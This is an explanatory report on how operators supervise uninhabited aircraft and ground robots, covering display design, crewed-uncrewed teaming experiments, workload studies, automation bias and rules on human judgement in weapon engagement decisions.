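In 2007, Curtis Nielsen, Michael Goodrich and Bob Ricks used simulated and real ground robots to test a display that placed the video inside a three-dimensional map, next to a model of the robot and facing the way the camera faced. Operators generally drove faster and hit fewer obstacles than with the usual separate windows for video and map. Most of the tests took place in simple indoor spaces where the robot could map the walls. Outdoors, with an old map or a poor position fix, the video would appear in the wrong place.

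Symbols laid over the video give operators information without making them look elsewhere. Software can mark a bridge, label a road or outline a no-fly zone. In simulations at the US Air Force Research Laboratory in the 2000s, Gloria Calhoun, Mark Draper and colleagues found that such markers helped operators find landmarks. The team also surrounded the live video with computer-drawn terrain, which widened the operator's view without using more of the data link, although the drawn part showed only what was already in the database.

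A marker that is ten metres off may appear on the wrong lorry, and the operator may trust it. Symbols can also distract the operator from the scene behind them. In a NASA simulator study published in 1980, some airline pilots landing with symbols projected in front of them failed to notice another aircraft on the runway.

The US Air Force's MUSCIT programme applied the same idea to a whole station. Patzek and colleagues developed the station's controls, displays and decision aids together. After the first round of simulation, they moved information to where operators were already looking.

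If an operator following a lorry on video has to check the fuel on a separate page six times a minute, and each check takes two seconds, nobody watches the lorry for 12 seconds of every minute. A fuel bar on the edge of the video might cut each check to half a second, which would reduce the total to three seconds. MUSCIT's operators did find more targets after the redesign, although the comparison was imperfect.

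The edge of a video picture has limited room. If the fuel, link strength, next waypoint and commander's messages all move there, the operator again has to search for the one that matters. Designers therefore need to know which information operators use during each task. To find this out, Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 specialists in uninhabited systems in stages. The first groups listed the tasks and who or what should do them, and later groups worked out what information the operator and the automation had to exchange. The researchers asked the specialists about the work and left the choice of display format to designers, because experts' preferences about displays are often a poor guide to which ones work.

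### Sound, speech and touch

Operators can hear an alert while looking at something else, so alarms helped Dixon's student pilots notice faults sooner. At Nogales the alarm sounded but did not help, because it did not indicate what had failed. A voice saying "engine out" would have been more useful, though it takes about a second to hear and heavy radio traffic can drown it out.

Continuous sound can also warn of a problem before it becomes serious. In 2009 Birsen Donmez, Missy Cummings and Hudson Graham tested this with 39 military personnel supervising one or several simulated aircraft. Some heard a sound that changed as an aircraft drifted off course, while others heard a single alert. Those with the continuous sound reacted 1.9 seconds faster, an improvement of 19 per cent. However, the continuous sound interfered with a separate alert for aircraft that were going to be late. A station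 with a distinctive sound for every problem could be harder to understand than one with only a few sounds.

Speech can also replace typing and menus. In 2003, Draper, Calhoun and colleagues compared speech with manual entry, using pilots who entered data while flying a simulated uninhabited aircraft. Speaking the commands reduced entry time by about 40 per cent, and the pilots made fewer mistakes and flew better. The researchers cautioned that speech entry still had to be tested in a real station, where operators also talk to each other and on the radio. Modern speech recognition copes with noise much better than 2003 software did, but an operator may still have to speak an order to the aircraft while the commander is calling.

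Touch can restore some of the missing sense of motion. Around 2000, US Air Force researchers made the control stick shake when a simulated aircraft encountered turbulence. In some conditions, pilots rated their awareness of the turbulence higher than with the picture alone. These self-ratings are weaker evidence of a benefit than better landings would have been.

In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring*, Wang, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a vibrating vest with nine women and nine men at Cranfield University in England. Participants watched a simulated self-driving car or small aircraft through four camera views while up to three other vehicles approached it. These could come from eight positions in the car scenario and from 14 positions, at three heights, in the aircraft scenario. The vest vibrated on the back to indicate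 direction and on the front to indicate height. Each person tried the screens alone, the vest alone, and both together, then rated their own awareness and workload.

| Vehicle | Information from | Awareness | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Screens | 21.3 | 4.7 |
| | Vest | 23.7 | 4.6 |
| | Both | 25.5 | 4.8 |
| Aircraft | Screens | 16.0 | 5.4 |
| | Vest | 21.5 | 5.5 |
| | Both | 21.5 | 5.8 |

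Awareness was significantly higher with the vest, with or without the screens, than with the screens alone. Watching the aircraft was more demanding than watching the car. Wang and colleagues also analysed the parts of the awareness score separately. Participants felt they understood the situation best with the vest and screens together, but the vest alone did not significantly improve understanding over the screens alone.

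The experiment probably overstates how much the vest would help a real operator. The vest signalled approaching vehicles without error because it used the simulator's own data, while the screens only showed the scene. The vest therefore gave participants extra information as well as a signal they could feel. A fairer comparison would add an arrow to the screens pointing at each hazard. The results also depend on participants' judgements of their own awareness, which tend to follow confidence more closely than accuracy. Workload did not differ significantly between displays, but with 18 people the experiment could easily have missed a modest increase.

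### Three-dimensional displays

A three-dimensional view does not suit every task, even though vehicles move in three dimensions. In experiments published in 2001, Mark St. John, Harvey Smallman and colleagues found that people understood the shape of terrain better in a three-dimensional view and judged the relative positions of objects better in flat ones. In a slanted view, a low aircraft nearby and a high one further away can appear at the same spot on the screen. For the bridge flight, a three-dimensional view would help the operator see whether a ridge blocks the camera, and a flat map would be better for checking the distance to the air-defence site.

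In *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026), the operator wears a headset and sees a miniature three-dimensional city on a virtual table, with the aircraft moving among the buildings. A flat map and a written list of each aircraft's condition float beside it. The operator can let the aircraft inspect the buildings by themselves, draw a new route on the table, or fly an aircraft by hand.

Six experienced pilots, five of them licensed, tested it in Singapore with 5, 10 and 15 simulated aircraft. Each session lasted seven minutes, and the city had 532 points to inspect. The automation planned routes and avoided collisions, but aircraft sometimes lost satellite positioning and needed help. Three times per session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and questioned the pilots.

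| Average result | 5 aircraft | 10 aircraft | 15 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of aircraft condition (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Awareness of mission progress (0 to 1) | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.2 | 5.8 | 6.3 |
| Points inspected per aircraft | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

Xu and colleagues concluded that pilots could effectively supervise 5 to 10 aircraft. However, the pilots' awareness of the aircraft's condition had already fallen sharply at 10, and most of the professional pilots considered 5 realistic for actual flights. With 15, pilots tended to leave the aircraft alone until an alert sounded.

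The lower output per aircraft with 15 aircraft may have had little to do with the pilots. Together, the aircraft inspected about 480 of the 532 points, so few were left to inspect. A test in a larger city with more points would show whether the pilots or the shortage of points limited output.

The pilots mainly used the three-dimensional table, but turned to the list for alerts. One looked at the flat map when it was unclear on the table which way to turn an aircraft. In an early version, the view zoomed in on and followed whichever aircraft the pilot selected. Pilots lost track of the rest of the mission, so the researchers made the movement gentler. These details are useful to designers, but they do not show that the table is better than an ordinary screen, because nobody did the same missions with one.

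### Stations without a standard layout

Pilots who switch between crewed aircraft find airspeed, altitude and heading in the same T-shaped arrangement. In 2006, HFM-078 complained that control stations for uninhabited vehicles had nothing similar. Each manufacturer had its own design, so operators had to train for each station and gained little or nothing from what they already knew. The group wanted a standard to reduce training costs and errors.

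Habits formed on one aircraft can also do harm on another. The Nogales pilot had spent most of their time on the earlier Predator, whose console had no such lever to match, so they had not formed the habit of matching it. The two aircraft came from the same manufacturer, and their stations looked similar enough for experience on one to seem relevant to the other.

NATO's main standard in this area, STANAG 4586, defines the messages that pass between a control station and an uninhabited aircraft. A software module translates them for each type of aircraft. The standard also defines five levels of control, from receiving another unit's pictures second-hand to flying its aircraft from launch to landing. Two countries can therefore agree that one may point the camera on the other's aircraft without being able to steer the aircraft.

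STANAG 4586 lists what an operator must be able to see and do but leaves the layout to the manufacturer, so two compliant stations can have the fuel reading on opposite sides of the screen. Manufacturers can also add private messages for functions that the common set does not cover, and operators need extra screens for those aircraft. The standard has made it easier to connect a station to an unfamiliar aircraft, but an operator still has to learn the station.

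Common controllers come closer to what HFM-078 wanted, because one device with one set of menus controls several vehicles. *Exploring Human Autonomy Teaming Methods in Challenging Environments* (Stensrud, Valaker and Nummedal, 2023) describes how the US Army adopted portable controllers based on smartphone technology, together with a set of common interfaces for ground robots. The US Navy and Air Force each developed their own software architecture. NATO meanwhile restarted work on STANAG 4817, a standard for controlling vehicles in the air, on land and at sea.

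Norway's defence research institute has used much the same automation in experimental ground, underwater and air vehicles. Stensrud and colleagues, who work there, say this lets operators control several vehicles of different types, but they give no figures on errors or training time. Researchers could test whether skills transfer by training one group on a ground robot and then on an aircraft with the same controller, training another group on the aircraft alone, and comparing how long each group takes to learn the aircraft.

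A common controller can also recreate the problem at Nogales, because a device with a dozen buttons must use them for different functions on different vehicles. If the same button takes a photograph from a ground robot and stops the engine of an aircraft, an operator who switches between them will eventually stop the engine when trying to take a photograph. Designers can reduce the risk by keeping each button's function the same across vehicles wherever possible and by providing separate, guarded controls for actions that could destroy the vehicle.

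## Supervising uninhabited vehicles from a cockpit or armoured vehicle

An operator in a ground control station can usually give the uninhabited vehicle their full attention. In crewed–uncrewed teaming, people aboard a crewed vehicle direct uninhabited vehicles nearby, so the operator may also have to fly a helicopter, fire its weapons or watch for an ambush.

### Two jobs in one seat

The vehicle the operator is sitting in also has a neglect time, which can be very short. Suppose a pilot flying low can look down for two seconds at a time and must look outside for four seconds between glances. To give an uninhabited aircraft an order that takes 12 seconds of reading and tapping, the pilot needs six glances down and five looks outside, or 32 seconds in total. If the uninhabited aircraft can be left alone for 120 seconds, the simple fan-out formula gives 11 aircraft for an operator at a desk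 and fewer than five for the pilot.

Crewing a vehicle and supervising an uninhabited one tend to become demanding at the same time, because a single threat, such as a missile battery, can endanger both vehicles. Suppose a helicopter and an uninhabited aircraft each need attention for 10 per cent of a mission. They both need it at once for only 1 per cent of the mission if their needs are unrelated, but for the full 10 per cent if the same events cause all the demands.

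Limited space and vehicle movement restrict the design of the controls. A screen has to fit among the flight instruments or on the pilot's thigh, and a gloved finger can easily miss a small button when the vehicle shakes. People reading a screen inside a closed vehicle also feel movement they cannot see. In 1999 Patricia Cowings of NASA and colleagues reported that soldiers working at screens in a US Army armoured command vehicle became motion sick and performed worse while the vehicle was moving.

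Operators in a cockpit or armoured vehicle are also in danger. Fear can narrow their attention, and a hit on their own vehicle can leave the uninhabited vehicles unsupervised. Simulators reproduce the operators' tasks far better than this danger.

### Apache crews with an uninhabited aircraft

The US Army wanted crews of its Apache attack helicopter to receive video from an uninhabited aircraft, control its camera and direct its flight. Durbin and Hicks (2009), in *AH-64D Apache Longbow Aircrew Workload Assessment for Unmanned Aerial System (UAS) Employment*, tested this with ten Apache pilots in a simulator in July and August 2007.

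The pilot in the back seat flew the helicopter. The copilot-gunner in the front seat, who already ran the helicopter's sensors and most of its weapons, also controlled the uninhabited aircraft. Its fairly simple automation could hold a position, go to a destination or follow a programmed route. An operator at a separate workstation could also fly it and talked to the crew by intercom. After two days of training, the crews flew ten daytime missions protecting an air assault in simulated Afghan terrain.

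Crews rated their workload on the Bedford scale, which is based on how much spare capacity the pilot has and runs from 1 (insignificant workload) to 10 (workload so high that the pilot abandons the task). The Army required a rating no higher than 6 and preferred one no higher than 5. Two experienced Apache pilots watched each mission and gave their own ratings.

| Average workload rating | Copilot-gunner | Pilot |
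|---|---|---|
| Crew, with the uninhabited aircraft | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Crew's estimate for a similar mission without it | 3.0 | 2.8 |
| Observers, with the uninhabited aircraft | 4.9 | 4.3 |

On average, neither crew member was overloaded, but copilot-gunners sometimes dropped tasks when they were busy. They missed radio calls, let the helicopter's own sensor drift to the end of its travel, and asked for control of the uninhabited aircraft's flight but did not take it.

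Evasive manoeuvres were the hardest task for the pilots, who rated them 5 on average with the uninhabited aircraft and 4 without it. Reacting to contact with the enemy averaged 4 in both seats. Several participants said they could not use the uninhabited aircraft while doing either task.

Copilot-gunners found targets more easily with the uninhabited aircraft, rating the task 2 with it and 4 without it. Its steep downward view made targets easier to pick out than they were from a low helicopter. The gunners could also find targets from further away, which gave them more time. A second vehicle can therefore reduce the work of a particular task even though it adds another sensor to manage.

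Eye tracking showed that the copilot-gunners watched the uninhabited aircraft's video mostly in place of video from the helicopter's own sensor. They spent 49 per cent of each mission looking at the display with the uninhabited aircraft's video and 14 per cent looking at the display for the helicopter's sensor, compared with 78 per cent on the helicopter's sensor in a single comparison mission without the uninhabited aircraft. They looked out of the window for only 6 per cent of the time with the uninhabited aircraft and 2 per cent without it. The pilot in the back seat looked outside for about 75 per cent of the time, but a pilot flying alone could not divide the work this way.

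The observers could see every cockpit screen and the positions of all the forces, and they noticed errors that the crews' low workload ratings do not reflect. Several crews flew close to or over enemy targets, or fired missiles from positions outside the permitted limits. One crew did not know which flight mode the uninhabited aircraft was in. The observers still judged all ten missions successful. Durbin and Hicks suggested that observers rate workload higher because they see more of the crew's mistakes. If so, a force that relies on crews' own ratings will probably underestimate their workload.

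The comparison to missions without an uninhabited aircraft is weak, because the pilots mostly estimated the workload of those missions instead of flying them. They also had little practice and knew that a crash could not kill them. The assessment supports giving the job to the front-seat crew member of a two-person helicopter, provided the crew can stop using the uninhabited aircraft when they come under fire.

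### A helicopter commander with an assistant system

In Germany's work for HFM-170, the commander of a two-seat transport helicopter had several uninhabited aircraft to scout the route ahead. In earlier helicopter simulator experiments, crews had severe problems guiding such aircraft by conventional methods. Researchers at the Bundeswehr University Munich therefore let the commander delegate whole tasks to the aircraft. They also developed an assistant system to help the crew in the cockpit.

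Brand and Schulte (2021), in *Workload-adaptive and task-specific support for cockpit crews*, describe a later version and explain how the extra aircraft change both crew members' jobs. The commander has to track events in several places and has less attention left for the helicopter, so the pilot who is flying takes on more of the helicopter's other work, including tasks the two would normally share. A test that measured only the commander's workload would not show the pilot's extra work.

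The assistant system has a list of the tasks each mission requires and the mental resources each task uses. It works as follows:

1. Software infers what each person is doing from their eye movements, use of the controls and speech, and compares this with the plan.
2. It looks for neglected tasks, sudden threats and periods when the planned tasks would overload someone.
3. If the crew member can cope with a neglected task, a message on the display draws attention to it.
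4. If another task would be too much, the system simplifies the work, for example by offering a solution that takes one button press.
5. If the risk is high and the crew member cannot cope, the system does the task and announces it aloud.

The researchers tested the system with experienced military helicopter pilots in a simulator. On one mission, the commander was busy with reconnaissance by one uninhabited aircraft and forgot to send another to check the next part of the helicopter's route. The system predicted an overload, had the planning software propose the missing task, and accepted the proposal itself because the task was urgent.

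In another case, a pilot was taking off in a heavily loaded helicopter as enemy troops approached. The pilot had not completed the after-take-off checklist, which includes switching on the helicopter's electronic defences. The system completed the checklist. The pilot rated this 6 out of 7 for support but 5 for how clear the system's approach was.

The crews and researchers reviewed 45 interventions in detail. Pilots found 87 per cent of them useful and felt supported by 84 per cent. They considered the type of help appropriate in 93 per cent but clearly understood what type it was in only 78 per cent. Brand and Schulte suggested announcing in advance how the crew and the system would share the work.

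According to the researchers, the assistant prevented the loss of the helicopter several times, for example by lowering the landing gear at the last moment. This is encouraging evidence for the assistant, but it also shows that experienced crews came close to disaster on these deliberately difficult missions. No crew flew the same missions without the assistant, so the experiment did not measure how much the assistant reduced errors or workload. The experiment also cannot show how many of the errors the crews would have made without uninhabited aircraft to supervise.

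In *Potential of the Unmanned Wingman in Manned-Unmanned Teaming Tested in Flight*, Mehling, Viertler and Paul flight-tested task-based control from a crewed helicopter. They expected it to reduce the crew's workload.

### Robotic combat vehicles at Fort Carson

The US Army tried a much larger crew for armed ground robots in 2020. In *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) studied a platoon at Fort Carson, Colorado, whose soldiers controlled the robots from inside modified armoured vehicles. The robots could partly drive themselves, but the software was at an early stage and safety rules limited their speed when they did.

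Each robot had an operator, who drove it, and a gunner. Eight soldiers therefore ran four robots, the same 2:1 ratio as for a Reaper. Another four soldiers crewed the two control vehicles, for a total of 12 people for four robots. The arrangement moved people out of the robots but did not let one soldier control several of them.

The four robot crews then fired live ammunition on a gunnery course. They reached the qualifying score of 70 out of 100 in 23 of 28 engagements. Two crews qualified in all seven of their engagements. The least experienced crew qualified in only three, because it was slow to identify targets and then to fire. The crews fought six of the seven engagements from a defensive posture, so the scores provide little evidence about shooting during an advance.

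The soldiers did well without trusting the robots much. They rated their agreement with statements about the robots from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral.

| Quality of the robot | Operators | Gunners |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent | 2.1 | 3.5 |
| Safe | 1.9 | 3.7 |
| Trustworthy | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| Capable of acting autonomously | 1.4 | 2.0 |

Operators also had little trust in the cameras and other systems meant to show them their surroundings, scoring it at 26 out of 100, compared with 51 from the gunners. Faults in the displays had made events harder to follow, and the soldiers could not always tell why something had failed. They chose to do many tasks by hand, even after substantial training.

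Operators may be right to distrust unreliable software and refuse to let it drive an armed vehicle. But manual driving takes one person's full attention for each robot, so the Army could not have reduced the crew without first making the automation dependable. Crew members can also influence each other's trust. The gunners rated the self-driving poorly although they had never used it, and Brewer and colleagues suspected that they had picked up the operators' opinion.

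The researchers also analysed what the crews said on four of the gunnery runs. Words about seeing and hearing made up 6 to 8 per cent of the conversation on most runs and about 4 per cent on the worst, compared with 2.7 per cent in ordinary language. Talking more about what they saw may have helped crews shoot better, or the crews that talked more may simply have seen more. Four runs are too few to tell which. The study did not report workload, so it cannot show whether one soldier could have done both jobs.

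The Army had planned light, medium and heavy robotic combat vehicles. In 2023 it narrowed the plan to a single vehicle, and in 2025 it halted the programme during a wider reorganisation. The Secretary of the Army, Dan Driscoll, objected to the cost, arguing that an $800 drone could destroy a robot worth about $3 million. The Army then looked for cheaper vehicles based on commercial designs. A cheaper robot that still needs two soldiers to run it saves no personnel, although the Army did not give this need as a reason for halting the programme.

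### Fighter pilots and Collaborative Combat Aircraft

Air forces want fighter pilots to direct several uninhabited aircraft without a second crew member to share the work. The US Air Force calls these aircraft Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs), jets that can carry weapons or sensors alongside a crewed fighter. *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the service has ordered two designs into production, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril. It wants them to start entering service around the end of the decade and plans to have at least 500 by 2032.

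Pilots of the F-22 are due to be the first to control collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) from the air, followed by pilots of the F-35 and the future F-47. The Air Force has not made clear how many CCAs it expects one person to manage. Past proposals range from three to eight per crewed fighter, and the pilot of a single-seat aircraft such as the F-22 would have to manage them all alone.

The pilot is supposed to give collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs) tasks rather than steer them. A typical order might send two CCAs ahead to search an area or assign one of them a target, and the aircraft would fly themselves. So far the US Air Force has concentrated on tablet-like touchscreens in the cockpit for giving these orders. Touchscreens are easy to add to an old fighter, but the pilot has to look down and take a hand off the controls to use them. Voice commands would avoid this, although they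 compete with radio traffic.

Flight tests have mainly shown that the connection works. In October 2025 an F-22 pilot used a tablet to command an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet that stands in for a CCA. *Autonodyne’s Bashi tablet aids F-35 to MQ-20 remote command demo* (Singsit, 2026) describes a later demonstration at Edwards Air Force Base that also used a beyond-line-of-sight data link.

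In early October 2026 an F-22 pilot controlled an actual CCA in flight for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The aircraft was a YFQ-44A, a test version of the Fury. The pilot gave it high-level directives (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*).

A flight with one fighter and one CCA cannot show how workload grows between one CCA and eight. A test with varying numbers of CCAs would also have to record how well the pilot flew and defended the fighter, because a pilot might keep all eight CCAs busy but fail to notice an incoming missile.

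In simulator experiments at the Bundeswehr University Munich in the early 2010s, German Air Force pilots managed several combat aircraft from a single-seat fighter cockpit. The pilot gave the team one mission order, the aircraft divided the tasks among themselves, and an assistant system supported the pilot. In 2025 researchers at the university presented an evaluation of software that recognises what a pilot is doing, so that an assistant system can help when the pilot switches between tasks. The simulator experiments support giving orders to the team instead of to each aircraft, but they do not show that an F-22 pilot could do the same in combat.

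On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, told a conference on military simulation and training that "massive cognitive load" was already overwhelming operators in general. Cropsey warned that with uninhabited aircraft, "I think we risk drowning people in the data" once everything is connected (Trevithick, 2 December 2026).

General Cropsey wanted a cockpit interface as intuitive as a mobile phone, which hides complicated electronics behind simple controls. Cropsey also wanted pilots to make their mistakes in virtual exercises before flying real missions. These are an official's judgements, given without measurements, but they carry some weight because Cropsey's office is responsible for buying and testing the aircraft. The phone comparison is limited, however, because a phone's owner can usually put it down if an app is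 confusing, while a fighter pilot may have only seconds to find out why a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA) has turned the wrong way.

### Choosing who has control

The case for controlling uninhabited aircraft from a cockpit is that the pilot is closer to them and can respond sooner. A radio signal takes less than a fifth of a millisecond to travel 50 kilometres, but about a quarter of a second to go through a geostationary satellite. Other things being equal, a signal sent from 50 kilometres away also arrives 100 times stronger than one sent from 500 kilometres away, which makes it harder to jam. A pilot who sees a threat can redirect an uninhabited aircraft without first explaining the situation to somebody else.

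Meitinger and Schulte argued that slow or failed links hamper remote operation, and that remotely operated aircraft can hardly coordinate with crewed ones in time. They proposed software aboard the uninhabited aircraft that could interpret the mission and the situation. A short link to the cockpit helps with coordination, but it doesn't give the pilot more attention to spare. Onboard software good enough to reduce the demands on the pilot's attention may also let a distant operator manage with a slow link.

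The Apache assessment is the best evidence that a shared view is useful. Crews found targets more easily and reported that they could attack them sooner. They also rated their situation awareness higher than they estimated it for missions without the uninhabited aircraft, but the difference was not statistically significant. Some crews nevertheless lost track of where the uninhabited aircraft was in relation to the helicopter and the target, so being nearby helps only if the display makes those positions clear.

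A separate operator can keep watching the uninhabited aircraft while the pilot dodges a missile. In the Apache simulator, one crew handed route reconnaissance to the workstation operator when the crew's mission changed and kept only the video, which gave the copilot-gunner time to prepare for the new task. The observers criticised another crew for neglecting the uninhabited aircraft while the crew was controlling it and not asking the workstation operator to search for targets.

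The separate operator can also be in the air. In 2025 an operator aboard an Australian E-7A Wedgetail, a radar aircraft based on an airliner, directed two real MQ-28 Ghost Bats and a simulated one against an airborne target. The E-7A has room for full-size consoles and for crew members who do not have to fly the aircraft. China has built a two-seat version of its J-20 stealth fighter, and many Western analysts expect the person in the back seat to direct uninhabited aircraft. Both arrangements still require communication, and a large radar aircraft is a valuable target.

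For a single-seat fighter, the evidence favours having a separate operator handle launch, transit and routine monitoring, while the pilot gives the uninhabited vehicles a few short orders during combat. The crews would have to agree beforehand who takes over if the pilot stops responding, and make any planned transfers of control before they reach the enemy.

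## Decisions to use weapons

Whoever controls an armed vehicle, whether on board or remotely, may have to approve an attack. A mistaken approval can kill civilians or friendly troops, whereas a mistake about a route or a camera usually leads to a delay or the loss of an aircraft.

### What an operator has to check

Suppose the aircraft watching the bridge carries a missile, and its software marks one of the lorries as a target. The operator has to determine whether it is the lorry that delivered steel bridge sections that morning or a farmer's lorry of the same colour that parked there an hour later.

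The operator also has to judge who is within range of the blast and whether waiting ten minutes would spare them. The law of war forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage, so somebody has to know what advantage destroying the target would bring.

Rules of engagement, a force's orders about when and against what it may use weapons, can be stricter than the law. They might allow attacks on bridging equipment but require a general's approval for any within 500 metres of a village. A commander often makes the formal decision to attack, with a lawyer's advice, but the operator has the latest picture and may be the only person who can see that the facts have changed since that decision.

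Finally, the operator must be able to stop an attack. The 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one. If a laser-guided missile takes 25 seconds to reach a bridge, and a child cycles onto the bridge after ten, the sensor operator can still steer the missile into the river by moving the laser, but two seconds before impact it is too late to do so.

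Some weapons give operators less opportunity to intervene. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, operators of earlier versions of the Switchblade 600, an American attack drone, gave up control at the final dive. They therefore had to finish every check before then.

### NATO's position in 2006

HFM-078 concluded in 2006 that a human should make the "ultimate decision to engage a target". Draper and colleagues argued that well-organised enemies mingle with civilians, avoid vehicles that look military and use sophisticated deception, so an autonomous machine has great difficulty telling civilians from military targets. They thought experienced people were better than machines at weighing the wider context, foreseeing the consequences of an attack and seeing through a new trick.

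They also argued that the lawful use of force depends on people with authority, competence and accountability. A commander may delegate some responsibility to a machine, for example through PACT contracts, but remains accountable for delegating it.

The argument about recognition depends on the technology, and software has become much better at recognising objects since 2006, though an enemy can still fool it by changing tactics. The argument about accountability applies however good the software is, but it doesn't establish that a person must approve every target, because a commander can also be accountable for sending out a weapon with strict limits on what it may attack.

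Draper and colleagues wanted an aircraft to be able to continue its mission when jamming cut its link, but they recognised a practical difficulty. Their example rule of engagement allowed force only if the operator authorised it, so an aircraft that lost its link could keep flying and filming but could not attack.

### How long each decision can take

Suppose one operator supervises eight armed vehicles, and each sends one engagement request (a request for permission to attack) within the same ten minutes. The operator has at most 600 ÷ 8 = 75 seconds per request. If monitoring the vehicles and answering the radio take 40 per cent of the operator's time, that leaves 45 seconds.

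Requests also bunch together. If two arrive at once and both need an answer within 75 seconds, the operator has 37.5 seconds for each. Even if every decision took only 30 seconds, there would be about a 3 per cent chance that the operator was free for all eight requests if they arrived at random over the ten minutes.

An operator might need 70 seconds to assess a request to attack: 30 to identify the target, 25 to search the surroundings and 15 to check the rules. An operator who has 75 seconds per request can just finish this work, but one who has only 45 must skip part of it or let some requests lapse. If the software needs approval to attack, the force misses some targets when requests lapse. If the software attacks unless the operator objects, it carries out some attacks that nobody has checked.

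### Automation bias

An operator who is short of time will be tempted to skip identification because the software appears to have done it already. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, can lead an operator to approve a wrong target or to overlook an ambulance because the software did not mark it.

Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested how far people defer to a machine in *Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024). More than 500 people took part in two experiments with a simulated armed drone. They saw a series of pictures marked as showing enemies or civilians, each for less than a second. They then saw one picture again without its mark, and had to decide from memory whether it showed enemies or civilians and whether to fire a missile. A robot gave its opinion, and participants could change their answer. They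 did not know that the robot's opinions were random.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time. Their first answers were right about 70 per cent of the time, but their final answers were right only about half the time. The researchers had shown them pictures of civilian victims beforehand and urged them to take the decisions seriously.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem for trained crews. Participants were members of the public who could not look at the marked picture again, so they had some reason to defer to an adviser they believed to be competent. A real operator can zoom in, wait or ask a colleague, but one with 37 seconds and a blurred picture is in much the same position as the participants.

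Ericka Rovira and colleagues (2007) studied a targeting task in which 18 participants matched friendly units to enemy targets, using software that was right either 60 or 80 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent, the software's errors harmed participants' decisions more when it recommended an attack than when it only organised the information. At 60 per cent, errors in both kinds of help harmed decisions. A fairly reliable aid that recommends attacks may therefore need more checking than one that only organises information.

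Human approval adds protection only if the operator can disagree for good reasons. Suppose software proposes 100 targets and five are wrong. An operator who rejects four of those five prevents four wrongful attacks, while one who approves everything prevents none. In both cases the record shows that a human approved every attack that went ahead. Draper and colleagues wanted interfaces that let operators assess the situation independently and see the reasons for a recommendation. An operator who sees only a red box labelled "military lorry" has little to assess.

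### The Patriot losses of 2003

The Patriot is a ground-based air-defence missile system, not an uninhabited vehicle, but its crews supervise software that classifies targets and can launch missiles automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both airmen. In 2004 the UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry found that the battery's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Patriot crew received no friendly identification signal from the Tornado, whose equipment had probably failed. They believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

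The board found several contributing causes:

- The software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, and were much too broad for the threat from Iraq.
- Crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training covered generic threats, but not how to recognise a false alarm.
- The battery was working without its full communications equipment, so its crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.

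If the crew had held fire, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. A 2005 report on Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised the identification equipment and the poor sharing of information between units. It also found that Patriot operated largely automatically and that operators were trained to trust the software. That suited a heavy missile attack, but in this war Patriot units faced nine ballistic missiles while the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties. If the software had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine real ones.

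The board recommended giving operators more control, which would require changes to the software, displays and training. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who studied the losses, warned that putting a person back in charge would achieve little unless that person had the expertise to question the system. Training that consists only of fast launches against real threats gives crews no practice in deciding not to fire.

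### Rules for interfaces and training

The main U.S. policy is the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which took effect on 25 January 2023 and also covers remotely operated armed vehicles. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Designers of both kinds must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment".

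The directive requires the interface to be readily understandable to trained operators, for example by clearly showing which actions are theirs and which the system will take. The interface must also give them transparent feedback on the system's status and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

The armed services must certify that operators have been trained to exercise that judgment and to use the weapon in line with the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. They must also review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions, including enemy interference. A crew trained to this standard should have practised with false alarms like the one in 2003.

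Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before development and again before use. Supervised systems that attack only equipment are exempt from this review if they either protect uninhabited vehicles or defend staffed bases against sudden or massed attacks. The interface and training requirements still apply to them.

None of these requirements includes a number. An evaluator can check whether a display shows the weapon's status, but cannot test against a minimum time per decision or a maximum number of requests per operator, because none is given. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the Pentagon for leaving "appropriate levels" ambiguous. According to Just Security, US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level depends on the circumstances. That is a fair reason not to set the same limits for every weapon,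 but a force could set limits for each weapon and mission.

NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as saying that under the US directive on autonomous weapons a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive's 2023 text does not require this in every case, since it sets out how officials may approve weapons that select their own targets.

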